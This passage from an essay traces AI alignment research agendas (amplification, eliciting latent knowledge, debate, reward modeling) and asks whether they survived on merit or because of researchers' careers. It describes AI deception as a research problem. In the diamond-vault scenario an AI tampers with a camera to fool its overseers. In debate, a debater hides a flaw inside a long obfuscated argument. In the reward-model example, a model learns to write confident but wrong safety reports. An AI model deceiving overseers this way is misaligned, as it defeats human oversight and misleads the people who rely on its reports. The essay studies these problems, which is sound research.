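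Three years before he changed jobs, Christiano had publicly accepted that most of these difficulties were real. He continued because he thought rival approaches faced the same ones and felt he was making steady progress. Even Yudkowsky, who did not think the proposal worked as it stood, recommended giving him as much money as he could use. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, Christiano was still relatively optimistic and thought that amplification probably shared subproblems with whatever would matter later, even if it was not the answer.

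### Christiano's reasons for moving on

In 2021 a reader of Christiano's posts asked, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* Christiano replied, apparently between March and December, that he still considered it a plausible way to train models that outperform people, although nobody had turned it into a fully specified algorithm. But he now saw two limits.

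The first was on what the method could get out of a model. Suppose a model has studied millions of maintenance records and can predict which transit lines will fail, using patterns nobody has put into words. A person who splits the question "Will this line fail?" into smaller ones gets an answer built from steps people can follow, but it may be worse than the model's own prediction. A competitor who trained only for accurate predictions would have a more capable system. Christiano had written about this in *Inaccessible Information*, a post from June 2020.

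The second limit was on the size of the question tree. Research on debate had found obfuscated arguments, whose flaws even the debaters cannot identify, and Christiano thought question trees had much the same problem. A tree could still be arbitrarily large compared with what its human overseer could handle, but the ability of the models answering the questions seemed to limit its size.

These limits led him to imitative generalization. Suppose planners want to know how many passengers a new kind of transit line will attract, and they have data only on older lines. The model's job is now to write a handbook, z, that explains what determines passenger numbers. Developers search for the handbook that maximizes

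log P<sub>H</sub>(z) + Σ<sub>i</sub> log P<sub>H</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, z).

The first term is high if people find the handbook plausible. The second is high if people who consult it accurately predict the passenger numbers y<sub>i</sub> of each older line x<sub>i</sub>. People then use the best handbook to make predictions about the new line, and a model learns to imitate them. This lets people use patterns that nobody knew before, provided the patterns make sense to them. A handbook with everything a strong model knows would be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need models to help them judge and use it, which would make amplification one component of the new method.

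Christiano called imitative generalization "pretty contiguous" with amplification. The two rested on very similar assumptions and had the same theoretical limit, which was what an enormous tree of people consulting one another could do. But imitative generalization could not handle every case either, and Christiano was now concentrating on the hardest cases.

His standard for failure was unusually strict. In the same reply, he described his research as a loop in which he proposed a training strategy that seemed to avoid catastrophe in every case identified so far, looked for a new case, even an unlikely one, in which it would fail, and began again. Recursive reward modeling, for example, would clearly break down in some possible situations, but he thought it quite plausible that these would arise only long after AI had transformed the world. Most researchers would therefore want to test how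 well it works in practice. Christiano was not comfortable relying on that kind of luck in his own research, but called this "just a methodological choice by me".

By this standard, a method can fail even if no experiment has gone badly. No experiment had refuted amplification. The evidence consisted of successes on toy problems, one inconclusive study of film reviews, and some mediocre summaries from a model that could read only a few pages at a time. A researcher content with a method that usually works would have had good reason to repeat these experiments with stronger models.

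Most of Christiano's reasons predate his departure. *Inaccessible Information* and the work on obfuscated arguments both appeared in 2020, and he said he had discussed some of the issues even before 2018. At that time he was unsure whether they would require a fundamentally different algorithm or only adjustments. The date he decided they were fundamental is less clear. He gave the full explanation only after founding an organization for theoretical research of this kind, so he had some motive to find it convincing. Still, his reasons are specific, and he had written about several of them while amplification was still his main agenda, so merit explains his decision better than the job change does. The job change may have mattered more for what happened next, since no other prominent researcher took over amplification and tested it by a more forgiving standard.

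### From amplification to latent knowledge

The hardest cases became the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others might swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it could not predict the video correctly. A "reporter" is another part, added to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The problem is how to train the reporter to reveal what the predictor knows.

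The obvious method, training the reporter on easy cases where people are sure of the answer, could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people are right, so training cannot distinguish them. If people ever make a mistake, training favors the human simulator, which makes the same mistake. Only the direct translator reports tampering that is too clever for people to notice.

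Christiano, Cotra and Xu worked through possible fixes as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a world in which it fails. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress toward a solution or an understanding of why the problem is hard.

ELK soon attracted newcomers. One entered a contest for solutions shortly after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, and later reviewed *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced ELK. This reviewer got most of the value from watching the builder and breaker at work. Another reviewer said there was "tons" of follow-up work, but believed the problem was still open. The second reviewer also thought the problem was an old one and praised the report's excellent packaging, so good presentation may partly explain why people took up ELK.

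But newcomers may not stay. The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that selection favors people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to do. In its example, one new researcher spends a few months on ELK, learns how hard it is, gets nowhere and moves to another field. Another spends a few months on debate, gets some small results and continues. If this is common, agendas can lose people because they tackle hard problems directly, which would make staffing a poor guide to merit.

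### Is a renamed agenda the same agenda?

Christiano did not think he had switched paradigms. He said his paradigm was to repeatedly propose training strategies and find cases that break them, and he regarded amplification and imitative generalization as two such strategies. On this view, discarding amplification did not end the agenda, because the research is supposed to progress by discarding strategies. At least one forum commenter has gone further and classed ELK as the same agenda as Christiano's earlier work, arguing that it is a different approach to scalable oversight.

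But if an agenda consists of a goal and a method, the two changes differed in how much of the agenda they kept. Imitative generalization kept the goal of supervising models that know more than people do, and it still relied on people working with the help of models. ELK kept the goal but is a problem, not a method, and question trees are not essential to it. Someone who had spent years learning how to split up questions would have had little use for that skill in ELK. So it seems fair to say that amplification continued under a new name for part of 2021, but not that it continues in ELK.

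Christiano kept the same goal and worst-case method as he moved from one agenda to the next, and much of the attention followed him. This is what we would expect if careers decided which agendas survive. But careers alone would not explain why he gave up the proposal that had made him well known in alignment, and his technical reasons explain that better.

### ELK after Christiano

In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce named Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute, which evaluates advanced models. This move is a better test of whether a research agenda can survive its proponent's departure than his exit from OpenAI, because ARC had to continue its theoretical research without him.

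ARC did continue, and it approached ELK by looking for heuristic explanations, which are mathematical arguments, less strict than proofs, about why a model behaves as it does. If researchers could explain why the predicted video normally shows a diamond, they might notice when it shows one for a different reason, such as tampering. The group remained small, and in 2025 David Matolcsi published a critique describing obstacles to its agenda. ARC's survival suggests that the agenda did not depend on Christiano's daily presence, but it does not suggest that the approach works.

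Elsewhere, researchers approached the problem experimentally. Some trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the model treats a statement as true. The 2025 survey by Arb Research lists papers on unsupervised elicitation and on detecting anomalies in "quirky" language models, as well as work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind on evaluating lie detectors for AI. Few of these researchers require a technique to work in every conceivable case. The topic attracted more people while the approach changed, as in the medical subfields whose star researchers had died. Here, though, the change began while Christiano was still at ARC, so his departure did not cause it.

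### Amplification without Christiano

Parts of amplification also survive in work that Christiano does not lead. Google DeepMind's amplified oversight team has kept the aim of using AI to help people supervise AI, but "amplified oversight" covers any such help, including debate. Recursive self-critique, proposed in 2025, keeps that aim too. If people cannot judge a model's answer, they judge a critique of the answer, or a critique of that critique. This assumes that each critique is easier to judge than what it criticizes. The method takes recursion from amplification, but it produces a chain of critiques instead of a tree of questions, and it is at least as close to recursive reward modeling.

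The startup Deep Cogito has kept the full name, and in 2025 it released language models that it said it had trained with iterated distillation and amplification. In its version, a model uses extra computation to reach better answers, learns to give those answers directly, and then repeats the process from its new level. This is closer to AlphaZero's training than to the transit example, because no person has to split the questions or combine the answers. Deep Cogito called the method an alignment strategy and presented it as a path to superintelligence that depends less on an overseer's abilities. But Christiano's case for safety relied on a trustworthy person whose values the model would learn along with its skills. Without that person, the cycle may still produce a more capable model, but his argument gives no reason to expect that model to be safe.

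## Did debate survive only where Geoffrey Irving went?

Amplification's proponent moved to a different problem, and nobody prominent took it over. Geoffrey Irving stayed with debate for much longer, but he changed employers three times between 2019 and 2026, and debate research has appeared everywhere he has worked. The agenda may survive only because he takes it with him. But each time he left, his old employer had to continue the work or drop it, so we can apply the departure test three times.

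| Employer | Irving's time there | Debate work in that period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 to 2019 | The 2018 proposal and the first experiments with human debaters |
| DeepMind | 2019 to December 2023 | Components for practical debates, then doubly-efficient debate |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | April 2024 to 2026 | A safety argument built on debate, then prover-estimator debate |
| Resolution | From June 2026 | Debate as one method in a portfolio |

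### OpenAI's experiments with people

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017. He spent two years there, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024). After the 2018 paper, he hired Beth Barnes to test debate with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019 and names Irving as one of the team's four main researchers.

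Two people who understood a physics puzzle played the debaters, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. A judge who found the puzzle confusing had ten minutes to read the exchange and choose. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the ice melts into that much water.) The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. It had first planned to check only whether debate beat simpler ways of informing a judge, but decided that the honest debater needed a clear, systematic advantage.

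At first honesty had no such advantage. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered attention away from weak points. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. The team then made debaters divide their arguments into short claims and argue about one disputed claim at a time. Dishonest debaters began wording their claims vaguely and deciding later what they had meant, so the team added cross-examination. A debater could now question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which could not tailor its answers to later arguments. People can approximate this by debating in teams of two. In theory, cross-examination extended debate from problems in PSPACE to problems in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check.

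They could not solve the next problem. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about any long honest argument, and the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart.

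Their simplest example of an obfuscated argument involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge because it is so hard to factor. The honest debater says the number has smaller factors, and supports this with a test that can detect factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would need to know roughly where the factors are to know which. Anyone who could always tell which claim is false could factor the number by trying different values of X.

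Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. The physics arguments worried them more. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They defend that claim in the same way, and keep going until they either reach something true or collect enough false assumptions to support their answer. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

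If an argument of this kind has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random will miss the mistake 99 times out of 100. The judge therefore usually can't distinguish the flawed argument from a sound one.

This also undermined the theory. The results about PSPACE and NEXP assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class similar to NP except that the fast algorithm that checks a proof may also use random numbers. Debate could still help people verify arguments too long to follow unaided, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

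After Irving left OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano continued the work on debate there for about another year, while Irving commented on drafts from outside. By April 2021, when Barnes appeared on the alignment podcast AXRP (2021), she was still at OpenAI but no longer working on debate, and Christiano was starting his own organization. Before Christiano left, he and Barnes had published a technical reason for stopping, a problem they had failed to fix after fixing several earlier ones. The end of the work at OpenAI therefore fits an explanation based on merit better than one based on careers.

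Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the problem and now considered it overly optimistic to hope that debate could verify even intractably large arguments. They thought researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or could find reasons to trust what models learn from data, without checking each case through debate. Christiano took the second route with imitative generalization, so the problem itself helps explain why he turned away from debate.

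### DeepMind without Irving

Irving spent about four years at DeepMind working toward debate without completing a full version of it. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), he said that debate was still his agenda but his team had not yet got to long debates with many rounds. Most of the questions about whether debate would work were still open.

Irving's team had been building parts for debate. One was GopherCite, a language model that supports its answers with quotations from sources. A debate has to end at a fact the judge can check, and few facts are known to everybody, so quotations allow debates on more subjects. Another project used one language model to generate questions that would make a second one misbehave. In the 2018 design, the judge stayed silent until the end. Irving now thought judges should ask questions and say what they currently believed, so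 that debaters could correct misunderstandings during the debate.

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 for AISI, a British government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how to make them safe. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalled that he had expected the move to mean setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. DeepMind was losing the researcher most closely identified with debate, and he did not expect to resume the work elsewhere. If research on debate depended on his presence, it should have faded after he left.

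DeepMind published a large test of debate in 2024, and Irving was not an author. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had strong language models debate each other on nine tasks, with weaker models as judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random.

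The comparison with judges who answered unaided was less encouraging. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but gave mixed results when the judge had the same information and was less able. The second case is closer to the supervisor with the chemical plant report, who can read the whole document but doesn't understand the engineering.

Two years after Irving left, DeepMind still employed people who worked on debate. Arb Research's 2025 survey listed Zac Kenton and Jonah Brown-Cohen among the company's safety staff, and Brown-Cohen was leading work on a new debate protocol. But debate is only a small part of DeepMind's safety work. None of the 14 outputs the survey lists for the company has "debate" in its title, although the survey files some staff members' papers under other headings.

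Debate research continued after Irving's departure more clearly at DeepMind than at OpenAI, but only DeepMind's experiments were independent of him. Brown-Cohen developed the theory with Irving before and after Irving left DeepMind.

### Debate at universities and Anthropic

People who had never worked for Irving also took up debate. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher described experiments at New York University that used half of the university's debate team. Judges who could not see the story did significantly better and were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories. Human judges were 88% accurate with the debates and 60% accurate without them, while model judges were 76% accurate with them and 48% without.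 *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* described another line of experiments based on the 2018 proposal.

Not all of this work came from outsiders. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, co-wrote the 2018 paper, and Ethan Perez, one of Khan's co-authors, had worked with Irving at DeepMind. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described his own main agenda, debate between AI systems before a human, as a fork of the earlier work. But three of the five debate papers that the 2025 survey lists under using AI to align AI come from groups other than Irving's, and amplification has nothing comparable under its own name.

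These experiments show more about whether debate helps than about whether it can withstand obfuscated arguments. Barnes's team had also tried questions about texts that the judge could see only in short quotations. It chose physics because the judge would face unfamiliar concepts. It also set a target of 90%, while later researchers mostly asked whether debate beat a baseline. Irving has complained that follow-up experiments on scalable oversight were too underpowered to detect obfuscation. So debate may have kept producing encouraging results partly because researchers had stopped testing it where it had failed.

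### AISI after the team left

When Irving started at AISI in April 2024, he spent about 80% of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Research on debate resumed through this work. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) presented a draft safety case for a model trained by debate. The case needed evidence that honesty is the best strategy in the debate game, that training has led the model to that strategy, and that the model will keep behaving well once people use it.

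Jacob Pfau was on UK AISI's new alignment team, and the institute described scalable oversight as the team's initial focus. AISI had therefore become the third of Irving's employers to work on debate, even though he had not planned to do technical research there. By then his own role was shrinking. He had spent most of his time on alignment, but he gradually reversed the split until alignment took up about 20% and advising other research teams took up the rest.

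UK AISI also paid outsiders to work on alignment. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grantees of its Alignment Project, chosen from more than 800 applications, with £27 million available in total. The fund covers many approaches besides debate.

Irving left AISI in 2026 for family reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that moving back to the United States was better for his partner, and that London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work. He still advises the institute and has called his job there his favorite to date, so nothing suggests he left because of a problem with debate or AISI.

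This departure isn't a good test of whether AISI wanted debate for its own sake, because Pfau, Alex Holness-Tofts and other members of the alignment team went with him to Resolution. If debate research now stops at AISI, the reason may be that nobody is left to do it. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, another funding program of that kind is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

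AISI still has an alignment red team, with Robert Kirk as acting lead, according to *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, a page from MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. A red team looks for misbehavior in existing models, while debate is meant to supervise models whose work people can't check. So the red team's existence shows that AISI still works on alignment, but not that it still works on debate. It is also too soon to tell, since Resolution launched only in June.

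### Two attempts to repair debate

While others ran experiments, Brown-Cohen and Irving worked on obfuscated arguments mathematically. Their first attempt, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, written with Piliouras, appeared in 2023, shortly before Irving left DeepMind. It was meant to limit the work of the honest debater as well as the judge. Under the original theory, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to win, but under the new rules a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many.

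Suppose a model reaches an answer in a million small steps, each simple enough for a person to judge, and commits to a record of them all. A second model repeats the calculation and points to the first step where its result differs, and the person judges only that step. A dishonest model can't hide a mistake in a long record, because an honest opponent that can do the calculation can also find it.

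This assumes that a model can write out the whole argument in steps that people understand. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why that may be impossible. An argument that takes a model only a few steps in its own terms may take far too many in terms a person can judge. For example, an engineer might see at once that a valve will fail but need a whole textbook to prove it to someone with no training. The debaters would then have to start from the short version, break it into simpler and simpler claims, and follow only one path down. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of debate.

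Brown-Cohen and Irving's second attempt, prover-estimator debate, appeared in 2025 and deals with this case. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a person can judge it.

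In the argument with 1,000 steps and one hidden mistake, Bob can give every step a 99.9% chance of being correct. To beat him, Alice has to know which steps deserve a different number, but she doesn't know where the mistake is either. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are correct is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. Bob therefore no longer has to find the mistake to resist the conclusion and avoid losing.

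But Bob can treat a sound argument the same way. Even if all 1,000 steps are correct, he can give each of them 99.9%, and Alice may be unable to convince a judge that the right figure is 100%. Together, these small doubts would defeat a true conclusion. To prevent this, the method requires the argument to be stable, meaning that its conclusion holds even if the estimates are slightly wrong. An argument from several independent lines of evidence can be stable, but a long chain that fails if any step fails is not. Barnes and Christiano had already run into this problem with honest arguments about physics, where a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small claim before the honest side could win.

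Alice must also know how to answer the claims correctly, and the two debaters must have similar abilities. In comments on the work, Irving explained that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, which in practice means using the same model or a similar one. If Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that Bob could not assess.

Even if all of these conditions hold, the mathematics describes what happens when both debaters play well, and training might never produce debaters who do. For instance, a model might avoid trying honest strategies, so that training never rewards them. The people who judge the final claims may also share a bias, and then even good play leads to the wrong answer. And some knowledge doesn't come from step-by-step reasoning. Barnes told AXRP that debate is at best very inefficient for checking a rule of thumb that a model trusts because it worked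 on all its training data, since the judge would have to go through the data to confirm it.

In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution" to obfuscated arguments, and that current models are poorly suited to testing one. People can argue for hours and make hundreds of points, but models lose accuracy as they argue back and forth, and the exchange breaks down after a few turns. Hiding a flaw among a thousand steps requires debaters that can stay accurate for much longer. A good result with today's models may therefore mean only that they are too weak to produce such an argument.

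### One obstacle, two fates

Barnes and Christiano wrote in 2020 that obfuscated arguments might limit amplification as well as debate. Irving also named amplification as a method that could fail in this way once models outgrow human supervision. Amplification has no opponent who might find a flaw, but one wrong answer low in a large tree of questions can still make the final answer wrong, and the person at the top may have no idea where to look. Yet amplification shrank as an agenda after 2020, while debate continued.

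Christiano and Irving had different standards for giving up. Christiano looked for methods that would work even in the worst case, and moved away from both agendas after helping to document the obstacle. Irving wanted to try imperfect versions early and learn from them. In 2022 he told AXRP that he was not perfectly confident in debate, but hoped to reduce the uncertainties before safety depended on it.

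He also said that debate, in its most general sense, is just the idea of models that critique themselves, and that he was more confident in this idea than in any particular set of rules. An agenda defined this broadly is hard to refute, because a fatal flaw in one protocol leaves many others to try. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence of its merit.

Different standards do not explain everything, because Irving may not have fully appreciated the problem he was tolerating. Barnes and Christiano credited him and others with raising the general problem years before the experiments, and thanked him for feedback on their report. But he told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had not fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years earlier. If so, he persisted in 2021 and 2022 without having carefully judged that researchers could get around the obstacle. He already led a team at DeepMind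 that was building toward debate, which gave him a practical reason to carry on.

Another possible explanation for debate's survival is its ties to complexity theory. These were not much stronger than amplification's at first, since both methods reached PSPACE in the 2018 analyses and cross-examination took debate further only later. But debate is a game between two players, so a theorist can compare how much work each one does. Barnes and Christiano's finding therefore led to the exact question of whether an honest debater can win without doing much more work than a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and Irving could look for rules that made this possible, and prove when they worked, without waiting for models that could sustain a long debate.

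Progress on the obstacle can't explain why debate survived between the end of 2021, by which time Christiano had moved on, and 2023, when the first of the two repairs appeared. That progress also doesn't show that amplification was a dead end in theory. Irving regards both methods as ways to evaluate a very large computation without doing all of it. No one of his standing was working on the theory of amplification in those years, but someone who had might have found similar results.

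Debate is also easier to test. Barnes explained that researchers need 30 people to simulate a tree of 30 questions, because nobody is allowed to see the whole problem. A debate needs two debaters and a judge, whatever the size of the argument. Language models can fill all three roles, so a university group can run an experiment without a large company's support. This ease of testing fits the complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* that newcomers stay with debate because it gives them small results. It also helps explain why people with no stake in Irving's career took up debate.

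If Irving had followed Christiano to another problem in 2021, researchers at universities and AI companies would probably still have tested debate, because the experiments took few resources and the results were encouraging. But Irving co-wrote both of the main mathematical attempts to repair debate, and it isn't clear that anyone else would have started them. Experiments on debate have continued after his departures, but the theoretical work has not yet had to continue without him.

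### Debate in a portfolio

That test may come from a change in Irving's interests, since he is no longer relying on debate alone. His new nonprofit, Resolution, launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founding team came from AISI and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Resolution's first funder is the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, which confirmed a $160 million grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution receives $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. The grant is several times what AISI's Alignment Project had for all of its grantees.

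Resolution listed five research areas at its launch: scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory, heuristic arguments and the study of models' personas. Scalable oversight includes debate, "scientist AI" and, under its old name, amplification. The revival of amplification is only a plan so far, but it suggests that Irving does not think obfuscated arguments have ruled the approach out.

Irving does not think debate is likely to succeed. "We don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work", he wrote when he announced that he was leaving AISI. He favors combining scalable oversight with a better understanding of personas and of how models change during training. He wants Resolution to celebrate negative results as much as positive ones, so a proof that debate cannot work would count as a success there. The grant does not depend on debate either, so Irving can now give up debate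 without losing his staff or funding. That would have been much harder for a team built around debate alone after Barnes and Christiano's finding. But debate also has to compete with the rest of the portfolio for people and computing power.

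## Did reward modeling win because it was sound or because it was useful?

Reward modeling has not depended on its proponents for years. OpenAI kept using it after Irving, Christiano and Leike had all left, and companies that never employed any of them adopted it too. But the name covers two methods. Most of the commercial success has come from the plain version, which learns from people's unaided judgments. Researchers hoped to supervise very capable systems with the recursive version, in which AI helps people make those judgments.

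### From comparisons to scores

People often find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to give each one a score. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and their co-authors therefore showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then trained a reward model r to give scores that predict these choices. For two outputs A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

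P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Only the difference matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 12 and 11.

Suppose 100 supervisors compare two reports on the chemical plant. Report A confidently declares the plant safe, while report B lists several doubts, and 73 of the supervisors prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of −log P over the choices people made. If both reports have the same score, the average is 0.69. If A scores one point higher, the average falls to 0.58, but if A scores two points higher, it is 0.67. The best fit is a gap of about one point, which predicts that 73% of people will prefer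 A.

Suppose A contains a mistake in the pressure calculations that none of the supervisors noticed. The reward model still predicts their choices correctly, and the formula has no term for whether the plant is safe. A model trained to score well will learn to write reports like A.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied this method to GPT-3. To collect comparisons faster, they had people rank between four and nine responses at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. They then trained the language model to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty,

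r(x, y) − β log(π<sub>new</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>old</sub>(y | x)),

where π<sub>new</sub> and π<sub>old</sub> are the probabilities that the model gives response y to prompt x during and before this stage of training. If β is 0.2 and a response has become 1,000 times as likely as before, the penalty is about 1.4 points. A strange response that the reward model overrates by one point is then no longer worth learning. The penalty limits how far a model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct them. It also does nothing about mistakes that the reward model has learned from people.

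### What recursion adds

Leike and colleagues knew that plain reward modeling would not be enough. They wanted a method that keeps working as systems become more capable than people, and wrote that anything else "can only serve as a stopgap".

One example from Leike and colleagues was an AI system that writes fantasy novels. A person would have to read a whole novel to rate it, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Developers can train these assistants with reward modeling too. In general, agent A<sub>k−1</sub> helps a person evaluate agent A<sub>k</sub>, which then helps evaluate A<sub>k+1</sub>. Leike and colleagues compared this to a company in which every manager evaluates only their own staff, with help from other teams.

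Leike and colleagues also described how recursive reward modeling could fail. If the assistants overlook some aspect of the novel, the author model can handle that aspect in any way without affecting its score. One agent might therefore list the aspects to evaluate while another looks for gaps in the list. They left open a harder question, whether small mistakes by A<sub>k−1</sub> would cause larger ones in A<sub>k</sub>. If the errors stay bounded and each step produces an aligned agent, one could argue by induction, from each agent to the next, that the whole series is aligned.

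Recursive reward modeling resembles amplification, but as Christiano pointed out in 2021, it lets people judge an action by its results, so the model can act on knowledge that nobody else understands. This allows more capable systems, but a group of weaker agents must then keep a stronger one in check, and their failure could be catastrophic.

### The departure test

The team that brought plain reward modeling to language models changed leaders twice in about two years. Irving started it in 2018 and left for DeepMind in 2019. Christiano took over, then left in early 2021 as some of the team's members were turning the method into a product, and Leike replaced him. Ouyang and colleagues published their results in 2022 and listed Christiano as a co-author with his new affiliation, the Alignment Research Center.

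OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with the help of about 40 contractors, mostly on prompts from its customers. Labelers preferred the largest model's responses to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred InstructGPT's responses when it had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. By January, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

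Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company kept training its models on human feedback. Plain reward modeling therefore outlasted all three proponents at the company that had developed it most.

Outside laboratories took longer to adopt reward modeling. In early 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One commenter argued that among the other laboratories focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had set up its own RLHF pipeline, and discounted Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. But in July 2023 Meta, which had employed none of the three proponents, released its Llama 2 chat models and reported training them on more than a million human comparisons. Hundreds of people now do related work on the post-training teams of large companies.

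These results fit equally well whether reward modeling won because it was sound or because it was useful, but they rule out the idea that the plain version survives because a few well-known researchers keep it going.

Christiano himself doubted that RLHF mattered much commercially. The same commenter found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, at a time when few people realized how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Others pointed to two intermediate OpenAI models, the first trained on highly rated responses and the second with a reward model, but the two might also have differed in other ways.

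Christiano had a reason to play down the method, because critics had accused him of speeding up dangerous AI by making it profitable. InstructGPT offers better evidence, because Ouyang and colleagues compared several kinds of training directly. Labelers preferred a model trained on demonstrations over plain GPT-3, and they preferred models trained on comparisons over both. So the method was useful, though Christiano may be right that the chat interface contributed more to ChatGPT's success.

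### Did reward modeling win a lottery?

An idea can also win because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this the "hardware lottery" in a paper of the same name.

Her main example is neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. They were a good idea that looked like a bad one for decades because the available hardware and software didn't suit them. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the huge number of matrix multiplications badly, and popular programming languages were better suited to rival approaches based on logic. In the 2000s researchers began to use graphics processors, which were designed for video games. In 2012 Google needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another team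 did the same with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

If we consider only hardware, Hooker's argument does not explain why reward modeling did better than amplification or debate, because all three methods train neural networks on the same chips. But she also counted software among the tools, and the argument fits much better if we add the models and workers that a method needs. Reward modeling needed a language model good enough to be worth correcting, a standard learning algorithm, and contractors who could compare short texts. OpenAI had all of these by 2020. Amplification needed models that could answer parts of hard questions, and debate needed models that could sustain an argument.

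Reward modeling was itself premature at first. Christiano recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. In mid-2017 he and a colleague, Alec Radford, built a prototype that applied the method to language models. They used an older type of network because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was not yet available. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up, but the same approach worked two years later with better models. If Christiano had given up on it in 2017, people might now remember it as a failure.

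The lottery comparison is limited because lottery entrants compete for the same prize, while plain reward modeling solved an easier problem than the one amplification and debate were meant to solve. It helps people train models only on tasks they can judge, and no amount of luck with hardware would have changed that. Hooker also admitted that it is hard to know whether a losing idea would have succeeded with different tools.

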